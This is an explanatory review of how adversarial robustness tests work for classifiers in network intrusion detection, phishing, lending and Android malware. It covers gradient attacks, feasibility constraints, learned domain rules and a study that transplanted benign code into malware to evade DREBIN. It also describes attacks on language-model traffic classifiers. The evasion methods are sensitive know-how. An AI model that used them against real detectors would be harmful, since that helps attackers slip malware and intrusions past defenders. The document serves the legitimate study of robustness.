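# Testing Deployed Classifiers Against Adversarial Inputs: Lessons from Cybersecurity and Healthcare

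## How robustness tests work and why constraints matter

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to cause errors. Researchers study it mostly in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Lenders use classifiers to screen loan applications, and security software uses them to detect malware, phishing pages and hostile network traffic. A fraudster has a reason to look for inputs that such a model gets wrong, and testers use robustness tests to try to find those inputs first.

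Most of the standard tests grew out of work on photographs, where nearly any small change to an image produces another valid image. Other data are more constrained. For example, the numbers that describe a network connection depend on one another, and many combinations of them could not occur in a real connection.

Before a classifier can label a program, a patient or network traffic, software converts the object into a list of numbers, called its features. For a web page, these might include the length of the address and the share of links that lead to other sites. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes this conversion as a function from the problem space, which contains the real objects, to the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers. The classifier f then takes a list x and returns a label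 f(x), such as "phishing" or "legitimate".

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that a trained model misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model or its training data beforehand. Two of the early evasion studies NIST lists, both from 2004, concern spam filters. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two teams independently found that an attacker could use a model's mathematics to work out which changes would make it fail.

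Any test of evasion needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For example, the operator of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) wants malicious traffic labeled "legitimate" and gains nothing from the opposite mistake. In a white-box test the attacker has the model's internal parameters, while in a black-box test the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the answers. NIST regards black-box attacks as more practical. Its main reason for white-box testing is to cover the worst case, since a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one with less.

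### The standard test

Take an input x with the correct label y. The standard test looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ e.

The number e is the perturbation budget, the largest change the test allows, and the bars stand for a distance. Common distances include L∞, the largest change to any single feature; L2, the straight-line distance; and L0, the number of features changed. Some attacks search for the smallest d that produces an error instead of fixing e in advance.

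Trying every allowed change is hopeless when an input has thousands of features, so white-box attacks follow the gradient. During training, a quantity called the loss measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. The gradient of the loss gives, for every feature, the direction in which a small change would make the output worse. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack:

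x′ = x + e · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

The one-step attack moves every feature at once by the full budget, e, in whichever direction raises the loss. It works because these small shifts add up. In a linear model with n features whose weights have average size m, the attack changes the score by e × m × n, so the effect grows with the number of features even though no feature moves by more than e. Goodfellow and colleagues changed one network's label for a photograph with e = 0.007, which matched the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. With a much larger budget of 0.25, they raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9% on images of handwritten digits whose pixels range from 0 to 1.

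*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the one-step attack aims at speed and makes no attempt to find the best change. It relies on the slope at the starting point, and the slope may be quite different a short way off. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many smaller steps and computing the gradient afresh each time:

next x = Π(current x + a · sign(gradient at current x)).

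Here a is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget back within it. If a feature starts at 0.50 with a budget of 0.10 and a step size of 0.04, three upward steps would take it to 0.62, and the projection would return it to 0.60.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established PGD's reputation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from small images and a perturbation budget that let every pixel vary independently, and neither condition holds for a table of network records.

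Evaluators usually report either the attack success rate or robust accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, note that the two add up to 100% only if the attack starts solely from inputs the model had classified correctly. If a model classifies 90 of 100 inputs correctly and an attack flips 45 of those 90, the attack success rate is 50%, but robust accuracy over all 100 inputs is 45%. Readers therefore need to know which inputs a figure covers to interpret it.

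### What a small distance stands for

The budget is meant to ensure that the right answer stays the same. Without it, an attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog and count the new label as an error. A small budget works fairly well for photographs because pixels are continuous values in a fixed range, so changing each one slightly gives a picture that a person would take for the original. Mądry and colleagues say they chose their set of allowed changes to capture this visual similarity.

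In tabular data, the distance between two inputs doesn't reliably show whether a change affects the correct decision or would be noticed. The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues gives the example of a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed". Only one feature has changed, the smallest possible nonzero L0 distance, but the applicant is now a worse risk and the lender may be right to refuse the loan. A large numerical change can also go unnoticed, because people don't inspect the features of a network flow the way they look at a photograph.

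Researchers disagree about what should replace visual similarity. Some want adversarial examples in tabular data to keep their original meaning and look plausible to an expert. Others, including Kireev and co-workers, whose work the review covers, argue that any input that can exist and achieves the attacker's goal is a real threat, however odd it looks. The second view seems to fit fraud and intrusion better, because a successful attack does the victim the same harm whether or not the input looks odd. Both sides require the altered input to be possible.

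### Adding the feasible set

The remedy is a third condition:

f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ e and x + d in F.

The feasible set F contains the inputs that satisfy the field's rules and that the attacker can produce. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty et al., 2025) writes each rule as an inequality, g(x + d) ≤ b, and counts an attack as successful only if the altered input is misclassified and satisfies every rule. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch et al., 2025) also redefines the budget as an estimate of the attacker's effort, based on how many features change and how much each changes relative to its normal range.

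An attacker cannot change some features, such as a patient's blood group or date of birth, but image attacks include no constraint against altering them. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) treated race and sex as fixed in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and found that an image attack named DeepFool altered such features. Other features can change in only one direction. Pierazzi and colleagues mention software features, such as calls to the operating system, that an attacker may add to a program but not remove.

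Other rules concern the form of a value. Counts must be whole numbers, and a category must be one of those on the list. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of a phishing record in which a yes-or-no feature, whether the page uses a certain email function, has the value 0.5, which is impossible for a real web page. Gradient attacks readily produce such values because they treat every feature as continuous.

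Relations between features are harder to enforce. The same phishing record lists 100% of the page's links as empty and 20% as leading to other sites, which cannot both be true. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) uses a loan dataset in which the loan amount, interest rate and term together determine the monthly payment. The paper's botnet dataset has 360 rules of this kind, along with 324 fixed features.

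Finally, the attacker may have no access to part of the input. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes credit-scoring systems in which the applicant fills in some features and the lender's software then computes others, using methods the applicant never sees. Changing an answer can change the computed values, but the applicant cannot choose them. A test that lets the attack set them directly assumes control that applicants do not have.

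Of the 53 studies in the review, 38 enforced rules about the form of values, 33 kept some features fixed and 28 preserved relations between features. Only 13 did all three. The older practice continues in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), which tested its models with the one-step attack and PGD, and acknowledges that these attacks "will still result in broken network packet samples".

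### A network flow, worked through

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, gives a simple example of a constraint. The botnet data it describes include the number of connections, the average bytes per connection and the total bytes, and the total must equal the other two multiplied together.

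Suppose the classifier correctly flags a flow with 20 connections of 300 bytes each, 6,000 bytes in total. The gradient indicates that a lower total would make the flow look more legitimate, so an unconstrained attack reduces the total to 5,000 and changes nothing else. The classifier then labels the flow "legitimate", and the standard test counts the attack as a success. But no traffic could produce this record, because 20 connections averaging 300 bytes must total 6,000 bytes.

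Lowering the average to 250 makes the values consistent, since 20 × 250 = 5,000. Changing the number of connections instead doesn't work, because keeping the average at 300 would require 5,000 ÷ 300, or 16⅔ connections, and the number of connections must be whole.

After the repair, the evaluator has to run the classifier again because the repaired record is a new input. It has two altered features instead of one, so it may exceed the budget, or the classifier may give it its old label again. In 2021 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues ran PGD on botnet flows and then used a mathematical solver to bring the results within the rules. The solver succeeded every time, but none of the repaired records still fooled the model.

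Constraint-aware attacks therefore tend to build the rules into the search. One way is to subtract a penalty from the loss for every broken rule. In the flow above, the penalty would be the gap between the stated total and the true product, 1,000 bytes, and it would fall to zero as the average approached 250. Another way is to use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered records and repeatedly combines and mutates the ones that come closest to fooling the model within the rules.

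All of this assumes that the rules are correct. Evaluators can write them by hand or extract them from data, but an incomplete set allows impossible records. Even a record that satisfies every rule is only a list of numbers, and the attacker must still produce traffic or a program that matches it and carries out the attack.

### Three success rates from one model

A second example, with invented numbers, shows how much the choice of test matters. A classifier detects 100 malicious flows. An unconstrained attack alters each of them within the budget and flips 90 to "legitimate", but 80 of those 90 altered records are impossible. A constraint-aware attack with the same budget flips 55 of the same 100 flows, and all 55 altered records are possible. An evaluator could truthfully report a success rate of 90% by counting every flip from the first attack, 10% by counting only its possible records,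 or 55% by using the second attack.

The 90% figure measures how easily the model's output changes when its input numbers can change in any way within the budget. This is useful for studying the model mathematically, but it overstates the danger because most of the errors it counts can never occur on a network. A buyer who relied on it might reject a usable detector.

The 10% figure comes from discarding the impossible results after the attack. It is the more dangerous figure to rely on, even though it looks like the more careful choice. The unconstrained attack did not search for possible records and produced ten by chance, so the figure mostly reflects how often an attack that ignores the constraints happens to satisfy them. A buyer who read it as the risk of evasion would think the detector far stronger than it is.

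Only the 55% figure estimates what a buyer would normally want to know, how often an attacker limited to possible inputs can get past the model. It is a minimum, because a better search may flip the 45 flows that survived. Some of those 45 may also be among the ten that the other attack flipped by chance, in which case the known total is already above 55.

Real experiments show gaps at least as wide. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues attacked 389 botnet flows that a neural network had detected. PGD flipped all of them, but none of the altered records was possible. A genetic search that took the rules into account also flipped all 389, and every record was possible. A test that used only PGD and discarded the impossible records would have given the detector a perfect score, even though the genetic search evaded it on every flow. Ben-Tov and colleagues found a similar contrast using only PGD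 on a phishing classifier, with rules extracted from data. PGD produced records that both fooled the model and satisfied the rules for 3.3% of the test records attacked when it ignored the rules, and for 67.1% when it took them into account.

On the loan data, PGD flipped the model's decision on 22.2% of applications, but none of the altered applications was possible. The genetic search flipped 97.48% while obeying the rules. An unconstrained attack can use every input available to a constrained one with the same budget, so a perfect unconstrained search would never do worse. PGD had missed most of the model's errors. Even its raw success rate, which might be expected to exaggerate the danger because it counts impossible applications, made the model look much stronger than it was. Accounting for the rules does not guarantee a thorough search either. A version of PGD with penalties for broken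 rules succeeded on only 9.85% of the loan applications and none of the botnet flows.

*TabularBench* suggests that unconstrained attacks can also rank models in the wrong order. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy evaluated more than 200 models on five tasks in finance, security and medicine. Among models with ordinary training, they found no relation between robustness to unconstrained attacks and robustness to attacks that obeyed the constraints. Combining adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples, with extra synthetic data produced a clear relation in three of the five model designs. Where there was no clear relation, a team that chose its model by the unconstrained test could easily pick one of the weaker ones.

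## Network traffic and phishing pages: learning which inputs are possible

A constraint-aware test needs a list of rules, and for many kinds of data nobody has written one. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) tried to learn the rules from a dataset instead. Their method then attacks a classifier in the usual way and repairs any altered record that breaks a rule.

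They applied it to two datasets. NSL-KDD, a revised version of a collection from 1999, is a standard test for intrusion detectors. It has 125,973 records for training and 22,544 for testing. Each record lists 41 features of a network connection, such as its protocol, the bytes sent in each direction and the share of recent connections that ended in errors. The label is either "benign" or one of four types of attack, including floods that overload a service and probes that look for weaknesses. The other dataset describes 5,000 phishing pages and 5,000 legitimate ones, using 48 features of their addresses and code.

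### Learning rules by elimination

The first step uses an algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. It starts with every possible rule of a given form and deletes each rule that some real record breaks, leaving only rules that are consistent with all the data. The method needs no examples of impossible records, which datasets rarely contain.

A small example has two yes/no features, "UDP flow" and "TCP flag set". UDP and TCP are protocols for sending data, and the flags are markers that only TCP uses. Each candidate rule, called a clause, names one value, yes or no, for each feature, and a record satisfies the clause if it matches at least one of them. This gives four possible clauses. The example data contain three kinds of record: (yes, no), an ordinary UDP flow; (no, yes), a TCP flow with the flag set; and (no, no), which could be a ping, since pings use a third protocol, ICMP.

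| Clause | The only record that breaks it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UDP flow, or TCP flag set | (no, no) | Deleted |
| UDP flow, or no TCP flag | (no, yes) | Deleted |
| Not a UDP flow, or TCP flag set | (yes, no) | Deleted |
| Not a UDP flow, or no TCP flag | (yes, yes) | Kept |

The surviving clause means "not both", which is the correct rule. But gaps in the data make the learned rules too strict. If the data had contained no pings, for example, the first clause would also have survived, and the algorithm would have ruled out all pings.

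Real records also contain categories and numbers, so Sheatsley and colleagues let clauses refer to sets of values and used a clustering program to divide each numerical feature into ranges. The number of candidate clauses grows exponentially with the number of features, so they cut NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11 and the phishing data from 48 to 10. This lowered accuracy on NSL-KDD from 77% to 70%, while the phishing classifier stayed above 94%. Learning still took just over three days for NSL-KDD, nearly all of it spent on clustering. The process produced 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD and 1,995 for phishing. The 11 remaining network features don't include the protocol, so the learned rules could not have included the "not both" rule.

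Some of the rules it learned match what network engineers know. For example, a connection refused at the outset carries no data, and a packet with the same source and destination address never gets a reply. Another rule required connections with certain errors to be spread across many destinations. Sheatsley and colleagues traced this rule almost entirely to the probe attacks in the dataset. It describes how those attackers behaved, but the protocol doesn't require new attackers to do the same.

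### Rules that memorise and rules that generalise

How strict the learned rules are depends on how many values a clause may list for each feature. In a small example from Sheatsley and colleagues, one feature can be A, B, C or D and the other 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives 16 combinations. The data contain only A4, B4, C4 and D1.

If a clause may list one value per feature, only one rule remains, "D or 4". It accepts seven combinations, the four in the data plus D2, D3 and D4. With two values per feature, the remaining rules accept five combinations. With three, they accept only the four in the data. A clause that lists three values per feature forbids exactly one combination, and the algorithm deletes it only if that combination appears in the data, so every unseen combination stays forbidden.

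Rules that memorise the dataset never admit an impossible record, provided the data are genuine, but they also reject every new record. An attacker bound by them could submit only exact copies of records in the dataset, so a classifier that labels those copies correctly would have perfect robust accuracy, however badly it handled new records. Overly strict rules therefore exaggerate robustness by excluding inputs that a real attacker could produce.

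Sheatsley and colleagues therefore allowed one value per feature, which produces the loosest rules in this family and gives the attacker the most room. To check whether these rules generalise, they learned them again from the training records alone. The rules rejected 1.7% of the genuine test records in NSL-KDD and 0.45% of those in the phishing data. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that operators could monitor this rate in a deployed system, since a rise might indicate concept drift, a change over time in the data the system receives.

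Rules must accept genuine records and reject impossible ones, but the 2021 study tested rejection with just a few examples. Ben-Tov and colleagues later measured rejection on records of a bank's marketing calls, by taking genuine records and breaking a known rule in each. Valiant's rules, in the same loose form, accepted 99.1% of the genuine records but caught only 7.9% of the broken ones. Another kind of rule, which forbids certain combinations of comparisons between records, caught 75.1% of the broken records but accepted only 88.3% of the genuine ones.

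Rules in first-order logic can capture relations between the fields of a record that lists of values miss. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (2025) learns such rules for network data. Finding a minimal set of them is NP-complete, according to the paper, so no known method is fast in every case. Some of the learned rules come from the details of a particular deployment and may not hold on another network.

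### Crafting the examples and repairing them

For the second step, Sheatsley and colleagues trained small neural networks and gave the attacker white-box access. The attacker's goal was to get any wrong label. Each step of the attack moved a numerical feature by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so 35 steps could move it by about a third of its range. Categorical features switched from one value to another.

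An altered flood record must still describe a flood that works, but the dataset gave no way to replay the traffic and check. Instead, the adversarial attacks kept every feature within the range seen for the record's own class. If floods in the data always had high packet rates, an altered flood had to have a high packet rate too. This is a weak guarantee, because a record can have flood-like values in every column without describing a working flood.

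PGD changes every feature at each step, which tends to break many rules at once. The group's own attack, the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP), changes one feature at a time. For each feature, let a be the rate at which the score of the label the attacker wants rises as the feature increases, and let b be the same rate for all the other labels combined. The feature's saliency is

S = a × |b| if a and b have opposite signs, and S = 0 otherwise.

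The attack picks the feature with the largest absolute saliency and moves it one step up if the saliency is positive or one step down if it is negative. A feature ranks high when the same change raises the target label's score and lowers the scores of the other labels.

The third step uses a solver called DPLL (Davis-Putnam-Logemann-Loveland) to repair altered records that break a rule. DPLL looks for values that satisfy a set of clauses. It picks a value for one variable, works out what that implies for the other variables, and goes back to try another value if it reaches a contradiction. In the earlier example, the altered record (yes, yes) breaks the "not both" rule, and DPLL could repair it by changing the flag to "no".

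An unrestricted solver could satisfy the rules by rewriting the whole record, which would probably undo the attack. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore let it change at most 20% of the features, which is two when there are 10 or 11. The features it could change were those whose current values satisfied the fewest clauses.

They first tried to enforce the rules at every step of the attack. But some inputs sat on small islands of possible records, which they call "archipelagos", and the attack could not move far without leaving them. Repairing the record only at the end lets the attack pass through the impossible records between islands.

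### How much protection the rules gave

Up to 82% of the examples PGD produced broke the learned rules, and on both datasets the share was at least 60% after more than 10 steps. After 10 steps of CSP, at most 10% of the examples broke the rules. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) later ran seven standard attacks on NSL-KDD and checked the results against different rules, which covered protocols and yes/no values. They found that up to 80.3% of the examples broke these rules.

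In the 2021 study, enforcing the rules also restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy, with the largest recovery against PGD on phishing pages. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constrained domains are naturally more robust than unconstrained ones such as images.

That conclusion depends heavily on how they counted. When the solver could not repair a record, they scored it as correctly classified, reasoning that a vigilant system could discard a record that breaks the rules. The solver failed on about 40% of PGD's phishing examples, enough to account for the whole gain in accuracy. Ben-Tov and colleagues list the 2021 results for PGD as 60% of examples obeying the rules after repair and 60% both obeying them and fooling the model. If those figures are right, every repaired example in that run still fooled the model, and all the restored accuracy came from failed repairs. In shorter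 runs, however, the solver repaired most examples, and the model then classified many of them correctly.

A failed repair shows only that the solver found no possible version of the record by changing two features. An attacker might still find one. CSP's examples illustrate this, since the solver repaired nearly all of them under the same limit.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the conclusion using the same ten phishing features and the same kind of rules, but their own network. Their attack scales its steps to each feature's range and changes as few features as possible during the repair. Much of the apparent protection disappeared under this better attack, which fooled the model while obeying the rules on 87.6% of the test records, compared with at most 60% in the 2021 study.

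They also asked whether such records correspond to anything real. They collected 11 phishing pages from a public archive and tried to edit each page by hand to match the altered record. Six of the 11 (about 55%) could be rebuilt and evaded the classifier. On this small sample, adding thousands of learned rules to the attack was no better at producing records that could be built than simply changing as few features as possible, because the rules missed subtle relations between the proportions of different kinds of links.

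### The group's earlier answer

A year earlier, the same group had reached the opposite conclusion. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) asked whether constrained domains are less vulnerable and found that attacks on network data succeeded more than 95% of the time, a rate comparable to that for images.

The 2020 rules were simpler. The researchers chose the protocol as the primary feature, and it determined which other features a record could use. The rules allowed a feature value with a protocol if the two appeared together at least once in the training data. After the researchers split each categorical feature into yes/no columns, TCP flows could use 112 features, UDP flows 27 and ICMP flows 29.

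Their attack applied these rules as it ran. Suppose a UDP flow uses TFTP, a simple file-transfer service, and would look more benign if it used FTP. FTP runs only over TCP, so the attack switches the protocol to TCP and zeroes every feature that TCP does not allow. Against one NSL-KDD model, it succeeded on at least 99% of records in every attack class and altered about four features on average.

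Much of this success comes from the dataset. The attack often changed the service to IRC, an old chat system, and raised a count of file accesses, because records with those values were mostly benign. Some sets of only three changes, applied identically to every test input, made the model misclassify more than 80% of them.

The rules are also loose. They stop a UDP flow from carrying TCP features, but they hardly limit how values combine within TCP. Grini and colleagues point out that the rules cover less of the numerical relations, such as those between duration, packet sizes and byte counts. Switching a flow from UDP to TCP may also break the attack, since an attack that exploits one service may not work through another. Sheatsley and colleagues accepted that altered traffic must still carry out its attack, but they could not check this by replaying traffic from the 1990s on the hardware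 and software of its time.

The researchers asked what would happen if the features essential to an attack could not change. They locked random sets of features and attacked 317 records that the model had classified correctly, producing more than 17 million altered records. The attack's success rate did not begin to fall until the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 features. With five, it was slightly below 50%. This suggests that an attacker doesn't need control of most features, though the features a real attacker can control are not a random selection.

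The two studies use different rules, features and attacks, so their results aren't directly comparable. The 2020 result probably overstates the danger because its rules allow many records that could not occur, while the 2021 result probably understates it because PGD ignored the rules until the repair step. The later phishing results favour the 2020 result, at least for a classifier with no added defence.

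### Which features the attacker controls

Neither study worked out which features an attacker on a real network could set. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, published in July 2026, sorts them into three groups according to the attacker's control:

- Direct control covers what the attacker's own machine determines, such as the number of bytes it sends.
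- Indirect control covers statistics over many connections, such as connection rates, which the attacker can influence by behaving differently for a while.
- No control covers what the other machine, the network or the monitoring system determines, such as the bytes a server sends back.

In NSL-KDD, an attacker controls 20 features directly, 9 indirectly and 12 not at all. The 11 features in the 2021 study included the number of bytes sent back, which its attacks were allowed to alter. Sorting features into these groups takes judgment, and Li notes that borderline features such as duration may belong in different groups on different networks.

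Li's attack changes only the features the attacker controls directly. The attacker trains a substitute model on public data, alters records to fool it, and hopes the same records will also fool the target, which the attacker never queries. The targets were seven language models, which read each record as a line of text, and two conventional classifiers. The tests covered five datasets and perturbation budgets from 1% to 50% of each feature's range. Li kept the 27 pairings of language model and dataset in which the model classified unaltered traffic acceptably well.

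The table gives average attack success rates for Li's version of PGD. LightGBM is a conventional classifier built from decision trees. The last column counts only attack traffic and excludes benign records that the change turned into false alarms.

| Dataset | Language models | LightGBM | Language models, attack traffic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 28.6% | 32.0% | 39% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3% | 32.7% | 41% |
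| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1% | 47.8% | 78% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0% | 7.5% | 64% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8% | 44.1% | 57% |

Language models were therefore more vulnerable than LightGBM on two datasets, less vulnerable on one and about the same on the other two. The second conventional classifier, a neural network, looked far more robust than either, with attacks succeeding only 1% to 6% of the time on four of the datasets. Li warns that it may not be as robust as it looked, because the substitute was built from decision trees and attacks on it may transfer poorly to a neural network.

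The budget also had little effect on how often attacks fooled the language models. On NSL-KDD the success rate was 27.4% with a budget of 1% and 28.9% with a budget of 50%. On RT-IoT2022, one language model was fooled by 60.7% of guided attacks and 45.2% of random changes of the same size. When the model received the same records in a different text format, random changes worked at least as well as guided ones. Much of the measured weakness seems to be a general sensitivity to altered numbers, which an attacker could exploit with little skill.

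Li reports that none of the altered records violated the constraints, but this is true by construction. The check confirms only that the attack did not change features outside the attacker's direct control. Li states that the method does not enforce value types, so a record may contain a fractional number of packets. Nor does it enforce relations between features or ensure that the original attack still works. On NSL-KDD, rounding fractional values to whole numbers made no difference at a budget of 1%, but it cut the success rate by 3.6% at a budget of 5% and by 22% to 26% at budgets of 15% or more.

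Freezing features can even create impossible records. In UNSW-NB15, an attacker directly controls the number of bytes sent and indirectly controls the sending rate. Sending more bytes in the same time raises the rate, but an attack that freezes the rate can increase the bytes without changing it.

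## Android malware: evading detection with working programs

Apart from the six phishing pages that Ben-Tov and colleagues rebuilt by hand, every attack described so far produced only a list of numbers. Pierazzi and colleagues altered Android malware itself, then checked whether the resulting apps still started and whether a detector still caught them. They also worked out what an attack in feature space does and doesn't prove about real programs.

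### From features back to code

DREBIN, the detector in the main experiment, dates from 2014. It examines an app's files without running the app and records which components they contain, such as permissions, web addresses, screens and text strings. Each possible component is a feature, with a value of 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The classifier is linear. It adds up the fixed weights of the features that are present, plus a constant, and labels the app malware if the total is above zero. Features with negative weights therefore make an app look benign.

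An attacker can easily change a 0 to a 1 in a list of features, but making that change in a real app requires adding a component that fits in with the rest of the program. Let z be the app and φ the conversion from apps to features, so that x = φ(z). There is no general way to run φ backwards, because it discards so much of the program that many apps share one list of features, and because some lists match no app. φ also has no gradient, so the attacker cannot calculate which small edit to the code would shift the features in a chosen direction. Photographs are much easier to attack because each pixel can change independently.

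Changing a 1 to a 0 is harder still. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out in *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of newer Android detectors, that removing a feature may mean removing code that the malware needs.

### Four constraints on a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attack as a sequence of edits, T, which turns the app z into a new app T(z). The first constraint is that the attacker can make only certain edits, called the available transformations. For an image, these include any change that keeps pixel values whole numbers from 0 to 255. For a compiled app, they may be limited to adding code.

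The altered app must also behave like the original. Formally, z and T(z) must give the same result on every test in a set of automated tests.

The third constraint is plausibility, which people judge by inspecting the altered object. Their criteria depend on the type of object. Source code altered to disguise its author should still look as if a person wrote it, while an altered PDF may only need to open in an ordinary viewer.

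Finally, the changes must survive preprocessing, which is anything the defender does to a file before classifying it, such as deleting code that can never run. One earlier attack on PDF malware detectors depended on whether a file contained font objects, so a defender could easily stop it by removing that clue.

The four constraints together are called Γ. They imply rules for the features, called Ω, but Ω is looser because the features don't reflect some of the constraints. For example, an altered app should be about as large as a normal one, but DREBIN's list of components doesn't record size.

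### The side effects of each change

Suppose the attacker wants to add a feature that records a particular screen. The app then needs the code that defines the screen, any other code which that code uses, and a valid way to open it. All of this can bring in further features, which the study calls side-effect features. If d is the intended change and s is the side effects, then

φ(T(z)) = x + d + s.

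The attacker does not choose s to fool the classifier, so s may help or hinder the attack. The same code fragment can also have different side effects in different apps.

In an example with invented numbers, an app has a score of +1.0, and the attacker finds a benign-looking component with a weight of −1.2. In feature space, adding the component lowers the score to −0.2, and the app passes as benign. But the component's code also adds a web address with a weight of +0.5 and a text string with a weight of −0.1. The real score is +0.2, so DREBIN still labels the app malware and the attacker has to add something else.

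Side effects matter most when an attack barely crosses the decision boundary. If an attacker has already pushed the score as low as Ω allows, side effects cannot help, but the attack may have enough margin to evade detection despite them.

### What a feature-space attack proves

Let t be the label the attacker wants, here "benign". The first theorem gives a necessary condition for a real attack:

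If some T satisfies Γ and f(φ(T(z))) = t, then some d satisfies Ω and f(x + d) = t.

In the proof, subtracting x from the altered app's list of features gives a change d that includes any side effects. This d obeys Ω because every valid app does, and it produces the label t. So every successful program corresponds to a successful attack in feature space.

The reverse does not hold in general. The second theorem gives a condition under which it does:

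Suppose some allowed change to an Android app's feature vector would make the classifier assign the label the attacker wants. If every allowed change to the feature vector can be produced exactly by an allowed modification of the app itself, then some allowed modification of the app will make the classifier assign that label.

Under the added condition, the attacker can realise every allowed feature change exactly, with no unplanned side effects. This is roughly true of images but rarely of software. Attackers also do not need the condition to hold, since one realisable change that fools the model is enough.

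The first theorem is more useful for testing. If an evaluator can prove that no change within Ω fools the model, then no valid program can fool it either, and the evaluator does not need to build any. Failing to find such a change does not prove that none exists. In the botnet experiment described earlier, PGD found no possible record that evaded the detector, but a genetic search found one for each of the 389 flows.

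If an attacker can only add features, defenders can sometimes prove that a linear detector will keep detecting a piece of malware. The most damaging attack adds every missing feature that has a negative weight, so if the score is still above zero after that, no attack of this kind can succeed. With a monotonic classifier, adding features can never lower the score, so any malware it detects stays detected whatever the attacker adds. Pierazzi and colleagues note that in a study of Windows malware, this protection caused many false alarms and reduced the detection rate by an average of 13%.

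Even this guarantee holds only for the edits assumed in the proof. An attacker could instead start with a benign app, which has a low score, and insert a small piece of malicious code. The perturbation budget also limits the guarantee, because a proof that no set of 20 changes can fool the model does not rule out that 21 changes could.

### DREBIN and its hardened version

Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN designed to resist evasion, limits the size of every weight so that no single feature can change the score much. Suppose an app has a score of +2.0. If the most negative weight is −1.0, adding two features can bring the app to the boundary, but it takes at least eight if no weight can go below −0.25.

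Pierazzi and colleagues trained and tested both detectors on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malware. They labeled the apps using VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products. They counted an app as malware if at least four products flagged it and as benign if none did, and discarded apps flagged by one to three. They used two-thirds of the apps for training and the rest, including 5,952 malware samples, for testing.

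Before any attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of these malware samples and missed 10%, while Sec-SVM, the hardened version, detected 4,108 and missed 31%. The attack used only the detected samples.

The attack transplanted fragments of code from benign apps into the malware, together with whatever the fragments needed to be valid. The researchers had measured the features each fragment added, so they could choose fragments whose total effect lowered the classifier's score. The attack never removed code, and the transplanted code never ran, which was meant to leave the malware's behaviour unchanged. One version of the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, while the other continued until the score was well inside the range of benign apps.

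Every variant that the tool produced without an error evaded detection, for both detectors and both versions of the attack. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes.

Sec-SVM forced the attack to add more features, but this hardly made evasion harder, because software inserts the fragments and a single fragment can add several features. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM were also similar to those that evaded DREBIN on measures such as size and complexity. The original evaluation of Sec-SVM overrated the defence because it treated every changed feature as extra effort for the attacker. Evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 changed features on average, so a test with the 20-feature limit used in one earlier attack on Android malware detection would probably have made the defence look strong.

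### How far the perfect score holds

The 100% figure excludes the apps for which the transplanting tool failed. An appendix to the study gives the number of failures, and the table shows the result if every failure counts as a failed attack.

| Detector | Where the attack stopped | Tool errors | Evasion with errors counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Just past the boundary | 10.5% | 89.5% |
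| DREBIN | Well inside the benign range | 15.0% | 85.0% |
| Sec-SVM | Just past the boundary | 19.6% | 80.4% |
| Sec-SVM | Well inside the benign range | 26.7% | 73.3% |

Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the errors to bugs in a research prototype, which an attacker could presumably fix. But the errors were more common when the attack had to insert more code, as it did against Sec-SVM, so leaving them out favours the attack most against that detector. Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, may have been somewhat harder to evade in practice than the identical scores of 100% suggest. Even so, evasion rates of 73% to 90% are far too high to call either detector robust.

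The attacker also knew all the training data, features and model weights, so the result doesn't show how well an attacker without that knowledge would do.

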